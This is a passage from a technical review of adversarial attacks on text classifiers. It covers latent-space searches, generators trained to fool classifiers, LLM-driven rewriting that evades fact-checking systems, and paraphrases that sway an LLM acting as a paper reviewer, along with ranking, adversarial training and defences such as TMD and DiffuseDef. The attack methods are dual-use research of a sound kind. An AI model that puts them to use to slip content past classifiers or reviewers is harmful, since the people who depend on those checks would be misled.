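that is, if it has damaged the translation more than it has altered the source.

This objection is fair for the *stehen* examples, where the translation changed because the source did, but it is much weaker for the dropped verbs. If an English sentence contains "walking" and its German translation has no equivalent, the translation is wrong, whatever sentence the search started from. It therefore doesn't matter whether the elderly people have become one man or how far the vector moved. Sentences from the latent space only need to be ones a person might plausibly write, which is easier than preserving meaning, but not all of them are. "A man is laughing walking down the ground" is hardly English, and a human translator might have dropped a verb from it too.

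## Attack experiments: later search methods and their success rates

The 2018 search checks only whether each query changes the label, so it can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Later attacks guide the search with the classifier's gradient, a generator trained in advance, a deliberate change of subject, or the classifier's class probabilities. Most have high reported success rates, but several no longer rely on a short distance in latent space, and the one that uses that distance again needs a separate measure of meaning.

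### Gradients on a sentence's code

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Sentence Generation with Gradient-based Perturbation*, let the classifier and the decoder read the same code. An LSTM encoder turns a Yelp review, cut to at most 30 word pieces, into a code $z$ of 512 numbers. A small network $h$ predicts from $z$ whether the review is positive or negative, and a decoder learns to write the review back. The attack is a single step of the fast gradient sign method, applied to the code instead of to pixels:

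$$z_{\mathrm{adv}} = z - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_z \mathcal{L}(h(z),\,y_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)$$

Here $y_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the opposite label, and the step reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}$ for that label. The gradient gives the direction without trial and error, but computing it requires the classifier's weights.

The main tests used $\epsilon = 0.02$. Changing each of the 512 coordinates by that much moves the code a distance of $0.02\sqrt{512}\approx 0.45$. Hsieh and colleagues regularised their encoder in the same way as the ARAE. If that included scaling every code to length 1, the attack moved codes by nearly half their length.

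They also tested the decoded sentences on Amazon Comprehend, an online service whose internals they could not see. Its accuracy fell from 77% on the original reviews to 61%, about the same drop as under a rival attack that replaces words. The decoded sentences were more fluent than the rival's, with a log-perplexity of 4.8 against 6.1. However, people who labelled the same sentences chose the original sentiment only 46.6% of the time, less often than the service did, so much of the service's apparent loss of accuracy probably came from reviews whose sentiment had changed.

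In one example, a review praised the staff of a tyre shop as "very friendly, knowledgeable, and incredibly helpful", and with a large enough $\epsilon$ the decoder wrote that they were "pretty busy, not knowledgeable". This would be expected from the design, because the step follows the direction that $h$ associates with negative reviews, and the decoder has learned to write negative reviews from codes in that direction. Hsieh and colleagues count this gradual change of polarity among the advantages of their method, but it would be an advantage for rewriting a review in a different tone, not for an attack.

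*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) leaves the review unchanged and adds a sentence in front of it. It generates this sentence by shifting the latent code of a seed sentence and decoding the result. The added sentence can differ in meaning from the seed, as long as it doesn't change the correct answer.

Their autoencoder follows the grammar of the sentence. A parser links each word to the word it depends on, which gives a tree with one word at the root. The encoder combines the words' vectors upwards until the root holds a summary of the sentence, and the decoder writes the words from the root down, along the same tree. An attacker can change either the root vector or the vectors of the individual words. In both cases, gradient descent looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

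$$\|\delta\| + c\,f(z+\delta)$$

where $f$ falls as the classifier's score for the chosen wrong label rises above its other scores, and $c$ sets how much that matters compared with the size of the change. The search works with a smooth approximation to the choice of words and picks actual words at the end.

Wang and colleagues first attacked a classifier, built on the pretrained language model BERT, that predicts a Yelp review's rating from one to five stars. They tried to push low ratings to five stars and high ones to one star. By changing the word vectors, they reached the chosen rating for 99.0% of reviews, compared with 97.4% for an existing gradient attack that could edit the same added sentence. In one case, the prediction moved from most negative to most positive when the seed "I kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around" was changed to say "chickens and chickens".

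Those attacks used BERT's weights. Sentences made against a different classifier made BERT give the chosen rating 49.9% of the time. They made it give any wrong rating 68.6% of the time, but not all of those errors can be credited to the attack, because BERT had already misrated 29.7% of the reviews before it.

The root vector is the nearest thing in this model to a latent code for the whole sentence, and changing it worked much less well than changing the word vectors. Changing the root reduced BERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 36.3%, whereas changing the words reduced it to 0.7%. Wang and colleagues found the same order in question answering, where they added the sentence to the end of a paragraph. The BiDAF model answered 60.0% of questions exactly right on the intact paragraphs, 29.3% after changes to the root and 15.0% after changes to the words. Replacing the tree model with an LSTM autoencoder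 brought the method closer to an ordinary latent search and weakened it further, with BiDAF still answering 51.3% correctly. The LSTM model also reconstructed its input less accurately, so the missing tree may not be the whole reason.

### Generators trained in advance

All these attacks start afresh for every input. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, instead train a generator once and then use it without querying the classifier at all. The generator is a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives a class as well as a code, so that a user can ask for a positive or a negative film review. Its training loss has three parts:

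$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}} + \phi\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} + \sum_k \mathcal{L}^{k}_{\mathrm{disc}}$$

The first term is the usual VAE loss. The second, weighted by $\phi$, falls as the target classifier, a convolutional network, gives more probability to the wrong label. The third comes from discriminators, one for each class. A generated "positive" review therefore has to look like a real positive review while the classifier labels it negative. Training requires access to the classifier's weights, but afterwards each attack takes 0.014 seconds.

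For existing reviews, the generator fooled the classifier on 87.1% of a Rotten Tomatoes test set and 92.8% of a set from IMDB, another film site. TextBugger, an attack that misspells words or replaces them with synonyms, succeeded on 85.1% and 90.5%. The generator passes the original review's code to the decoder with no change except the random draw that every VAE makes, so the latent distance is close to zero. Training has instead adapted the decoder to write text that the classifier gets wrong. In one negative review, it turned "read the novel" into "love the book". A small Δz can therefore limit a change of meaning only if the decoder is faithful.

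The generator can also write reviews from scratch, given a random code and a requested class. The attack succeeds when the classifier's label differs from the requested class, which happened for 90.2% of these reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and 93.9% on IMDB, compared with 10.3% and 20.1% for a plain VAE without the adversarial term. Removing the discriminators raised the success rates slightly, to 94.1% and 94.3%, but reduced the share of valid reviews from 75% to 15% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 73% to 12% on IMDB. Ren and colleagues judged validity by hand on samples of 100. They explain that the easiest way to get a "positive" review classified as negative is to put words such as "bad" in it.

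In *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019) use a latent code to represent the change to a text rather than the text itself. As in a VAE, the decoder receives a random draw from the encoder's Gaussian, but it produces one small vector for each word of the review. The attack adds each vector to its word's embedding and takes the nearest word in the vocabulary, which gives a new review of the same length. This is still word substitution, but a single code coordinates all the substitutions.

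Bose and colleagues attacked an LSTM classifier on IMDB, changing at most 15% of the words. The attack succeeded on 71% of the reviews used to train the generator and 61% of unseen ones. These rates fell to 9% and 20% when training skipped the nearest-word lookup instead of approximating it smoothly. Because the code is random, an attacker can draw another if the first fails. They report that up to 100 further draws brought an average absolute improvement of 60% on IMDB. This cannot mean 60 percentage points, because adding them to 61% would exceed 100%. If it means that 60% of the failures eventually succeeded, the total would be about 84%.

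### Changing the product and keeping the verdict

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) object in *CAT-Gen* that searches in an intermediate space often produce sentences unrelated to the input. They reproduce an output of the 2018 method in which "two friends waiting for a family together" becomes "the two workers are married". They instead decide in advance what may change. In Amazon reviews, the product category should not affect whether the reviewer was satisfied, so they change the category and try to keep everything else the same.

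The decoder receives a sentence code $z$ and a second vector $c$ that represents the category. In the first stage of training, it learns to copy reviews of up to 25 tokens. In the second stage, the vector for another category replaces $c$, and a category classifier pushes the decoder towards text that fits the new category. The attack keeps $z$ fixed, generates a version of the review for each of the other nine categories, and selects the one that gives the sentiment classifier the highest loss. This search has nine candidates, whereas the 2018 search had thousands.

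CAT-Gen's output shares less wording with the original text than the output of two synonym attacks does. Its BLEU score against the original is 38.8, compared with 64.3 for the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues and 68.9 for TextFooler. Wang and colleagues treat the low score as a sign of diversity, but it could just as well indicate lost content. They measured fluency by perplexity under three language models. CAT-Gen's text had the lowest perplexity under two of them, and TextFooler's was slightly lower under the third.

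In their most striking result, CAT-Gen's attacks transferred to a second classifier more often than those of two other methods. Wang and colleagues collected successful attacks on one sentiment classifier, then trained another with a different architecture and tested it on them. The new classifier labelled 85.6% of the TextFooler examples and 80.5% of the genetic examples correctly, but only 51.5% of CAT-Gen's. Wang and colleagues conclude that their attacks are more robust. But a label counted as correct if it matched the original review's, and some of the published examples suggest that the original label no longer applied. A complaint that a book was "lacking in good directions" became, for kitchen goods, "covered in good directions". A happy owner who "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife" became one whose "only problem" was being tired of "the same old kindle". If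 the sentiment has changed, a good classifier of any architecture will assign a different label, and the example will appear to transfer.

### Evolution strategies in a pretrained VAE

Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, return to moving the latent code, but with a much stronger decoder and better use of the classifier's outputs. Their method, S2B2-Attack, works in the latent space of OPTIMUS, a large VAE with BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder. They fine-tune OPTIMUS for one epoch on the training texts of each dataset they attack.

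The attacker cannot see the classifier's weights but does see the probability it gives each class. Let $F(x)_i$ be the probability of class $i$ for text $x$, and $y$ the correct class. The adversarial loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x^*) = \max\Big\{0,\; \log F(x^*)_y - \max_{i\neq y}\log F(x^*)_i\Big\}$$

which is zero as soon as some wrong class is at least as probable as the correct one. Suppose the classifier gives a news item 0.90 for business and 0.06 for its second choice. The loss is $\log 15$, about 2.7. If one decoded sentence brings these probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30, the loss falls to $\log 2$, about 0.7. The label is still "business", so the 2018 search would discard that sentence like any other failure. S2B2-Attack uses it to decide where to look next.

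Without the classifier's weights, Moraffah and Liu have to estimate the gradient. They do so with natural evolution strategies, a method that optimises the centre of a cloud of random trials instead of a single point. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw $p$ random shifts $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_p$ from a Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2 I)$.
2. Add each shift to the original code, $z_i^* = z + \delta_i$, and decode the results into sentences $x_i^*$.
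3. Query the classifier on each sentence and compute its loss.
4. Move $\mu$ so that the next cloud is centred closer to the shifts with low losses.

For the last step, the method uses the fact that the gradient of an expected loss equals the expected value of the loss times the gradient of the log-probability of the draw. For a Gaussian with fixed $\sigma$, this gives the estimate

$$\nabla_\mu J \;\approx\; \frac{1}{p\,\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\mathcal{L}(x_i^*)\,(\delta_i-\mu), \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\,\nabla_\mu J$$

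where $J$ is the average loss over the cloud and $\eta$ is the step size. Take a single coordinate with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and suppose that a shift of $+1$ has a loss of 0.5 and a shift of $-1$ a loss of 2.5. The estimate is $(0.5-2.5)/2=-1$, so $\mu$ moves in the positive direction, towards the sentence that came closer to fooling the classifier. With 20 draws in each of 50 rounds, an attack needs at most 1,000 queries.

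Moraffah and Liu compare this method with five sentence-level attacks, including the 2018 search. The results for these two methods against BERT are below. Similarity is the score that the Universal Sentence Encoder gives to the original and altered text.

| Dataset | Success, S2B2-Attack | Success, 2018 search | Similarity, S2B2-Attack | Similarity, 2018 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four topics) | 81.2% | 70.2% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
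| IMDB (sentiment) | 62.2% | 44.6% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 66.9% | 38.6% | 0.71 | 0.48 |

S2B2-Attack did better on both measures on every dataset, and results against two other pretrained classifiers, RoBERTa and XLNet, were similar. Its text was also more fluent, with a perplexity of 99 on IMDB against 137. But the two attacks differ in their decoders as well as their search methods. OPTIMUS is far larger and had been trained on each dataset, whereas Moraffah and Liu took the 2018 system with ready-made weights from a public collection of attacks. That system was designed for ten-word sentences, not whole film reviews.

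An ablation separates the two. It keeps OPTIMUS and changes only how the attack uses the classifier's answers:

| Search with OPTIMUS, against BERT | Success, AG News | Success, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | 81.2% | 62.2% |
| Pick the candidate with the lowest probability for the correct class | 77.3% | 52.3% |
| Try candidates until the label changes | 75.4% | 45.9% |
| No feedback from the classifier | 69.1% | 40.1% |

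The search in the third row uses the classifier's outputs in the same way as the 2018 search, which reached 70.2% and 44.6% with its own decoder. On AG News, then, about half of the 11-point advantage comes from the better model and half from the better search. On IMDB, almost all of the advantage comes from the better search.

The success rate in the bottom row is oddly high for AG News, where text decoded without any guidance fooled BERT on 69.1% of items. AG News has four equally common topics, so swapping each item for an unrelated one would change a perfect classifier's label 75% of the time. For IMDB, which has two equally common classes, that figure is 50%, and the unguided attack reached 40.1%. The decoded texts were evidently related to the originals, since their average similarity scores were 0.66 and 0.50. But an ordinary BERT classifier labels about 95% of genuine AG News items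 correctly. If two thirds of unguided rewordings change its answer, either BERT is extraordinarily sensitive to wording or many of the rewordings have lost the topic, and we can't tell which from the success rates.

The published examples support the first. "British eventers slip back Great Britain slip down to third" becomes "British eventers drop to third place", and BERT changes its label from sports to world news. A Yelp customer's "best cappuccino I've had since Italy" becomes "the finest I've had since Italy", and the label changes to negative. Both are valid adversarial examples, but they were hand-picked, and averages of 0.65 to 0.72 suggest that the typical output was looser.

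### What the similarity penalty implies

The loss above contains nothing about meaning. Moraffah and Liu write that slightly perturbing the code keeps the result close to the original, but also that nothing in the search keeps the perturbation small enough to preserve the meaning. They therefore minimise

$$\mathcal{L}'(x^*) = \mathcal{L}(x^*) + \lambda\,\big(1-R_{\mathrm{BERT}}(x,x^*)\big)$$

where $R_{\mathrm{BERT}}$ is the recall form of BERTScore. BERTScore takes a vector for each word that depends on its context, matches every word of the original with the most similar word of the new text, and averages the similarities, with more weight on rare words:

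$$R_{\mathrm{BERT}}(x,x^*) = \sum_i w_i \max_j u_i^{\top} v_j$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the vectors of the original and new words, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Since the sum runs over the words of the original, it barely penalizes added words. For example, "The staff were not friendly" contains a match for every word of "The staff were friendly".

Moraffah and Liu attacked RoBERTa with $\lambda$ set between 0, which removes the penalty, and 2. As $\lambda$ rose, the success rate fell and the similarity to the original sentences rose. Some of the successes at $\lambda=0$ must therefore have come from sentences that strayed further from the original meaning. Moraffah and Liu settled on 0.5 and 1.

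Their comparison of search methods cannot confirm this. Moraffah and Liu state that they left every similarity constraint out of the comparison, to be fair to the methods without one, but the figures for evolution strategies are identical to the main results, down to the fourth decimal of the similarity score. Either the main results did not use the penalty, or the comparison did. If the comparison used it, the penalty may explain why evolution strategies had the highest similarity there.

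Moraffah and Liu base their penalty on a comparison of the decoded words rather than on latent distance, which suggests that they did not trust the distance as a measure of meaning. If it were a good measure, penalizing it directly, as in SPARTA, would be the natural choice and would take almost no computation. They also suggest that the GAN's similarity scores are lower because a slight change to its code may change the meaning drastically.

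However, the perturbations in S2B2-Attack are large. Moraffah and Liu set $\sigma^2=1$ in all experiments, which is also the variance of the standard Gaussian prior. In $d$ dimensions, the random part of each shift is therefore about $\sqrt d$ long, while two codes drawn independently from the prior are about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. If OPTIMUS's codes follow the prior, a typical trial moves a code by about 70% of the distance between two unrelated sentences. The corresponding figure for the 2018 entailment attacks was less than 2%. The need for a penalty therefore shows that large moves can change meaning, which is unsurprising. Testing whether small moves preserve meaning would require varying $\sigma$ with $\lambda$ at zero, but the paper keeps $\sigma$ fixed.

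### Word swaps and language-model rewrites since 2025

Latent search has few recent successors among attacks on text classifiers, and SPARTA attacks a different kind of target. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys attacks that use diffusion models, which turn noise into data in many small steps. It describes one early attack on text classifiers, in which Qiu and colleagues train a diffusion model on text embeddings together with a stand-in classifier. The survey calls that line of work "essentially uncultivated" and found no follow-up that uses a diffusion model designed for words.

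Researchers still search latent spaces for adversarial images. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes a picture with the VAE from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adjusts the latent code by gradient descent, and decodes the result. Unlike text, images require no choice of words that would interrupt the gradient descent.

Researchers are still developing word-substitution attacks on text. *PivotAttack* (2026) and similar attacks need only the classifier's labels and are designed to change few words. *PivotAttack* reports a success rate of 12.9% on Yelp reviews with 1.6% of the words changed, and 51.5% on short film reviews with 6.0% changed. The genetic attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* uses the classifier's scores and changes more words. It cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5% by changing a fifth of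 the words, a success rate of about 77%. On AG News, it cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2% by changing 12% of the words, a success rate of about 23%.

S2B2-Attack's success rate on the same dataset was 81.2%, more than three times as high. However, it used up to 1,000 queries per text, while the other attack averaged 218, and it scored lower on Universal Sentence Encoder similarity, at 0.72 compared with 0.88. The comparison is rough because the two papers attacked separately trained classifiers. Nobody has shown how often S2B2-Attack would succeed if it had to reach a similarity of 0.88.

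Language models now offer another way to reword a whole sentence fluently, which was the aim of latent search. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One rewrites a political claim, and the other revises the instructions after each failure. The targets are fact-checking systems that look up evidence for a claim and return only "true" or "false". Each attack may use up to ten queries.

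On 500 claims, the attack succeeded against three modern systems in 40.3%, 30.4% and 20.0% of cases. It succeeded 97.0% of the time against a fourth system, which finds evidence by matching keywords. Four word- and character-level attacks never exceeded 3.9% on the modern systems. Bethany and colleagues point out that this comparison is partly unfair. The older attacks need probabilities, which the fact-checkers do not output, so they had to be run on a substitute classifier, with no guarantee that the results would carry over. Direct access to the fact-checkers cannot explain the gains from revising the instructions, though. Without revision, the success rates on the modern systems were 35.9%, 20.1% and 14.6%.

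These success rates are lower than those of S2B2-Attack, but the conditions are much stricter. A rewrite counts as a success only if it meets two similarity thresholds, GPT-4o finds its central assertion unchanged, and it passes a grammar check. Bethany and colleagues set the thresholds with the help of three annotators, who judged 200 pairs of claims. S2B2-Attack trades similarity against success but sets no minimum similarity.

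Even these checks may miss changes in meaning. Successful rewrites used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals. "The senator reportedly voted against the bill" is a weaker claim than "The senator voted against the bill", so a fact-checker can be right to treat them differently. The annotators agreed only moderately well on whether two claims meant the same thing (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), and no one rated the successful attacks.

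*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) gives better evidence on whether an attack preserves meaning. It rewords the abstracts of academic papers to influence the scores that a language model gives them, and human raters found no significant difference in preserved meaning between its output and ordinary paraphrases. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) has language models cooperate to attack classifiers that are themselves language models, working from written instructions without any training for the task. The S2B2-Attack paper reports that its method does not work on classifiers built from generative models.

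Neither Bethany and colleagues nor the 2026 genetic attack study tested latent search, so there is no direct comparison on the same targets. Rewriting still has a practical advantage, because a language model can follow an instruction to keep the meaning and try again when a check fails, whereas latent search can only change a code and decode the result. Latent search has the advantage of measuring how far each adversarial text lies from the original, but this distance is useful only if it tracks meaning.

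## Experiments that rank, train or defend classifiers with latent perturbations

The distance a latent search must move before a classifier's prediction changes can also serve as a score for that classifier, which seems harder to fool if the distance is larger. Zhao, Dua and Singh therefore proposed comparing classifiers by averaging this distance, Δz, over many inputs. This needs no labelled data, because the search compares only the classifier's own predictions. Other researchers have tried to improve classifiers, either by training them on generated texts or by correcting their internal representation of an input before they label it.

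### Ranking classifiers by Δz

Zhao, Dua and Singh compared three entailment classifiers on 1,260 test sentences and two digit classifiers on 100 images:

| Classifier | Average Δz | Share of inputs where its Δz was largest | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment: averaged word embeddings | 0.12 | 15% | 62.04% |
| Entailment: LSTM | 0.14 | 18% | 69.60% |
| Entailment: TreeLSTM, which also uses grammatical structure | 0.26 | 66% | 89.04% |
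| Digits: random forest of five trees | 1.24 | 22% | 90.45% |
| Digits: LeNet, a small convolutional network | 1.61 | 78% | 98.71% |

In both tasks, the more accurate classifiers had the larger average Δz. The differences between these particular classifiers are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0005), but the significance test can't show that a fourth entailment classifier would fit the pattern. Two unrelated measures would rank three classifiers in the same order by chance one time in six. The order is also unreliable for single sentences, since the TreeLSTM did not have the largest Δz on about a third of them.

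For digits, Zhao, Dua and Singh trained 80 classifiers with different layer sizes, regularisation and amounts of training data. Accuracy again rose with average Δz, and they conclude that the method can evaluate classifiers without labels. They did not repeat this check on text. A related series on digits used networks with 2 to 1,024 hidden neurons. Users are more likely to be choosing between two good networks, which is harder than telling a good network from one with two neurons.

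### What the ranking measures

All these comparisons are with accuracy on ordinary test data, and none shows that a classifier with a high Δz resists attacks. Δz can also rank a less accurate classifier above a more accurate one. A classifier that labels every pair "neutral" has an infinite Δz but would be right only about a third of the time on a balanced test. A perfect classifier would have a finite Δz, because the decoded sentence eventually needs a different label. A classifier that ignores the word "not" might keep the same label under larger perturbations and so get a higher Δz than the perfect classifier.

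Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that large perturbations sometimes produce inputs of a different class. They argue that the measure works because the classifiers concerned do take larger changes to fool. But if the correct label has changed, Δz partly measures how far the decoder can go before it changes the meaning, which is not a property of the classifier. The problem is probably worst for the TreeLSTM, which has the highest score in the entailment comparison, since readers found its adversaries less similar to the originals than the LSTM's.

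Error rates alone would put the three classifiers in the order that Zhao, Dua and Singh found. Suppose that each classifier labelled the original sentence correctly, that the correct label stays the same, and that errors are random. The simplest classifier, which is wrong on 38% of sentences, would then give a different answer after 2.6 distinct sentences on average. The LSTM would need 3.3 and the TreeLSTM 9.1.

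Work on images supports this explanation. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) distinguishes adversarial examples that leave the data manifold, the thin region of the input space where natural data lie, from those that stay on it. It finds that robustness to on-manifold examples is clearly related to generalisation (accuracy on new data). If latent search stays on the manifold, as its designers intend, Δz is largely another estimate of test accuracy. That could be useful where labels are scarce, but it adds little information about robustness.

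Random sampling can also distort the ranking, because Δz is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversary. Suppose classifier A's nearest adversaries are at a distance of 0.05, where only one vector in a thousand fools it, and classifier B's are at 0.12, where half of all vectors fool it. With 100 samples per shell, the search will usually miss A's nearest adversaries and may wrongly rank A as more robust.

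Finally, Δz distances depend on the model that supplies the latent space, so a ranking is meaningful only if every classifier is tested on the same sentences with the same trained networks. Values from separate papers can't be compared, and LeNet's 1.61 does not make it six times as robust as the TreeLSTM.

Zinkovich and colleagues rank models by attack success rate instead of distance. They compare six versions of three models that outline objects in images, using 300 queries from each of two datasets. For each query, they take the most damaging paraphrase found by SPARTA or three other attacks. A paraphrase counts only if it passes automatic checks on meaning and form and reduces the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines by a set percentage.

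LISA++ was clearly the most robust model on LLMSeg-40k, with an attack success rate of 40.0% for a drop of at least 10%, compared with 52.6% to 62.4% for the other models. On ReasonSeg, it ranked first for a 5% drop, third for a 10% drop and fourth on an average over all thresholds, although some of these differences are too small to mean much with 300 queries. Differences in accuracy also complicate the ranking, as Zinkovich and colleagues attribute GSVA's weak result on LLMSeg-40k to its poor segmentation of the original queries.

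### Training on generated reviews

Adversarial training adds adversarial texts to the training data, each with its intended label. Ren and colleagues did this with film reviews generated from scratch by their conditional VAE. They added 4,000 generated reviews to the Rotten Tomatoes training set, which has about 8,500 reviews, and 8,000 to the IMDB set. They then tested the retrained classifiers on new generated reviews, 1,000 for Rotten Tomatoes and 2,000 for IMDB. Accuracy on the generated reviews rose from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy on the original test data stayed stable.

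The starting figure is zero because the test contained only reviews that had fooled the classifier. The final figure is harder to interpret because the same generator wrote the training and test reviews. In Ren and colleagues' manual check, about three quarters of the generator's Rotten Tomatoes reviews were valid. Even if the check counted reviews that failed to fool the classifier as invalid, readers would have accepted the intended label for only about 83% of those that did fool it. A classifier that agrees with the intended label over 90% of the time has therefore probably learned some patterns in the generator's writing as well as the sentiment.

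As a control, they compared rewriting existing reviews with writing new ones, producing the same number of extra texts each way. Rewriting could supply enough adversarial texts only if the generator put more weight on fooling the classifier, which made the text less fluent. Writing new reviews gave similar accuracy with more fluent text. This favours writing new reviews, but they did not test whether training on either kind of text helps against a different attack.

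Wang and colleagues did test this with CAT-Gen, which rewrites a product review for another product category. They retrained a sentiment classifier four times, once on the original reviews alone and once with extra examples from each of three attacks. They then measured its accuracy on the original test set and on 1,000 held-out examples from each attack:

| Training data | Original test set | TextFooler examples | Genetic-attack examples | CAT-Gen examples |
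|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 91.9% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| With TextFooler examples | 92.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 52.7% |
| With genetic-attack examples | 92.2% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 51.2% |
| With CAT-Gen examples | 92.4% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 92.5% |

The first row is a control. The held-out examples had all fooled an earlier copy of the classifier, so that copy's accuracy on them was zero. Retraining on the same reviews alone raised accuracy to 49.3% for CAT-Gen and above 80% for the other attacks. Adding CAT-Gen's extra examples raised it from 49.3% to 92.5%, so they account for 43.2 percentage points of the gain.

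That gain hardly carried over to the other attacks. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on TextFooler's examples and rose by 0.5 on those of the genetic attack. Training on TextFooler's examples improved accuracy on the genetic attack by 5.7 points, perhaps because both attacks replace words with synonyms. It also raised accuracy on the original test set by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for CAT-Gen, although differences this small could be due to chance. Some of CAT-Gen's rewrites seem to have changed the sentiment, so a classifier that learned to label "covered in good directions" as negative would do well on CAT-Gen's held-out examples without getting any better at judging the sentiment of reviews.

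Moraffah and Liu report no adversarial training with S2B2-Attack. They say it would require too much computation, since every training step would need new adversarial samples. At up to 1,000 queries per text, one pass through the roughly 120,000 texts of AG News could take 120 million queries, each on a newly decoded text.

Skipping the decoder takes much less computation. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes training a detector on perturbed text embeddings, with a parameter that sets the proportion of adversarial training data. The paper hypothesizes that these embeddings provide a useful training signal even though they need not correspond to any possible text, and compares this approach with training on evasions written by a language model. Because the method generates no sentences, it doesn't need to preserve their meaning, but it also doesn't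 produce examples of sentences that the detector misclassifies.

### Moving representations back to the manifold

A learned space can also help to defend a classifier. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) describes a defence that moves the classifier's representation of an input back towards the representations of natural text. The defence is based on the off-manifold conjecture that adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold of natural data.

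The defence, TMD, works in four steps:

1. A pretrained language model such as BERT converts each natural text into a single vector $t$.
2. A GAN learns to generate such vectors. Its generator $G$ receives random noise $z$ and a discrete code $c$ that selects one of several clusters, and another network $Q$ learns to recover $c$ from a vector.
3. For a new text, $Q$ chooses the cluster $c_t$. The defence draws $k$ noise vectors and keeps the one whose output is closest to $t$:

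$$\hat t = G(z^*,c_t), \qquad z^*=\arg\min_{z\in\{z_1,\dots,z_k\}}\|G(z,c_t)-t\|_2$$

4. The classifier labels $\hat t$ instead of $t$.

TMD never decodes a sentence, so it avoids the abrupt changes of wording that affect latent attacks. Nguyen and Luu tested it on 1,000 texts per dataset against three attacks that replace words. These are BERT's accuracies on unaltered text and under two of the attacks:

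| Dataset | Defence | Unaltered text | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None | 94.4% | 27.9% | 39.0% |
| AG News | TMD | 94.3% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| IMDB | None | 92.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| IMDB | TMD | 92.2% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Yelp | None | 95.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Yelp | TMD | 95.2% | 40.9% | 28.6% |

TMD greatly improved accuracy under attack and barely reduced it on unaltered text. Across three language models, three datasets and three attacks, it beat all three rival defences in 23 of 27 comparisons. Even so, BERT-Attack still fooled the defended BERT on most IMDB and Yelp reviews.

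Nguyen and Luu also tested the conjecture by measuring how far the projection moved each vector. On IMDB, adversarial reviews were further from the learned manifold than the originals. Reviews with the same proportion of words replaced by random synonyms were about as close to the manifold as the originals, so replacing words does not by itself explain the difference.

TMD's defense depends on the discrete code. A continuous generator that receives only Gaussian noise produces a single connected region, whereas text embeddings form separate clusters. With such a generator, accuracy on IMDB under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3%. This weaker version also made random draws, and they gave it little protection, so TMD's robustness does not come only from random draws confusing attacks that rely on repeated queries.

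A closer match to the input did not make the defence stronger. Drawing too many noise vectors slightly reduced robustness. Refining the chosen vector by gradient descent lowered robustness from 33.7% to between 26.5% and 33.1%, depending on the step size. Nguyen and Luu suggest that the closest match may come from an improbable region of the noise space, off the true manifold. It may also reproduce more of the attacker's change.

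Their results may not extend to latent attacks, which they did not test. A fluent decoded sentence may already lie on the manifold, in which case the projection would have little to correct. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that a detector only needs to distinguish off-manifold from on-manifold inputs, but such a detector would also miss an adversarial sentence that stays on the manifold.

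More recent defences also correct representations, but not always with a learned generator. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, take the matrix $X$ of a text's token vectors and remove the direction $v_1$ that accounts for most of it:

$$X \leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^\top$$

They report better robustness on most of the eight datasets, with accuracy on unaltered text close to that of other methods. Removing more directions sharply reduced that accuracy.

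*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model instead. It trains a small network to remove random noise from the representations of unaltered texts and places it between the encoder and the classifier. For each input, the defence makes ten noisy copies of the representation, removes noise from each in five steps, and averages the results. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* recommends DiffuseDef as the main defence for testing diffusion-based text attacks.

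Adding DiffuseDef to an adversarially trained BERT classifier raised its accuracy under TextFooler attack from 54.7% to 84.5% on AG News and from 44.2% to 82.1% on IMDB. Accuracy on unaltered text changed by at most 0.2 points. These figures are not directly comparable with TMD's, because undefended BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 10.2% in this study and 27.9% in Nguyen and Luu's. DiffuseDef also helped against attackers who could use the model's gradients, although one such attack still reduced accuracy on IMDB to 28.2%.

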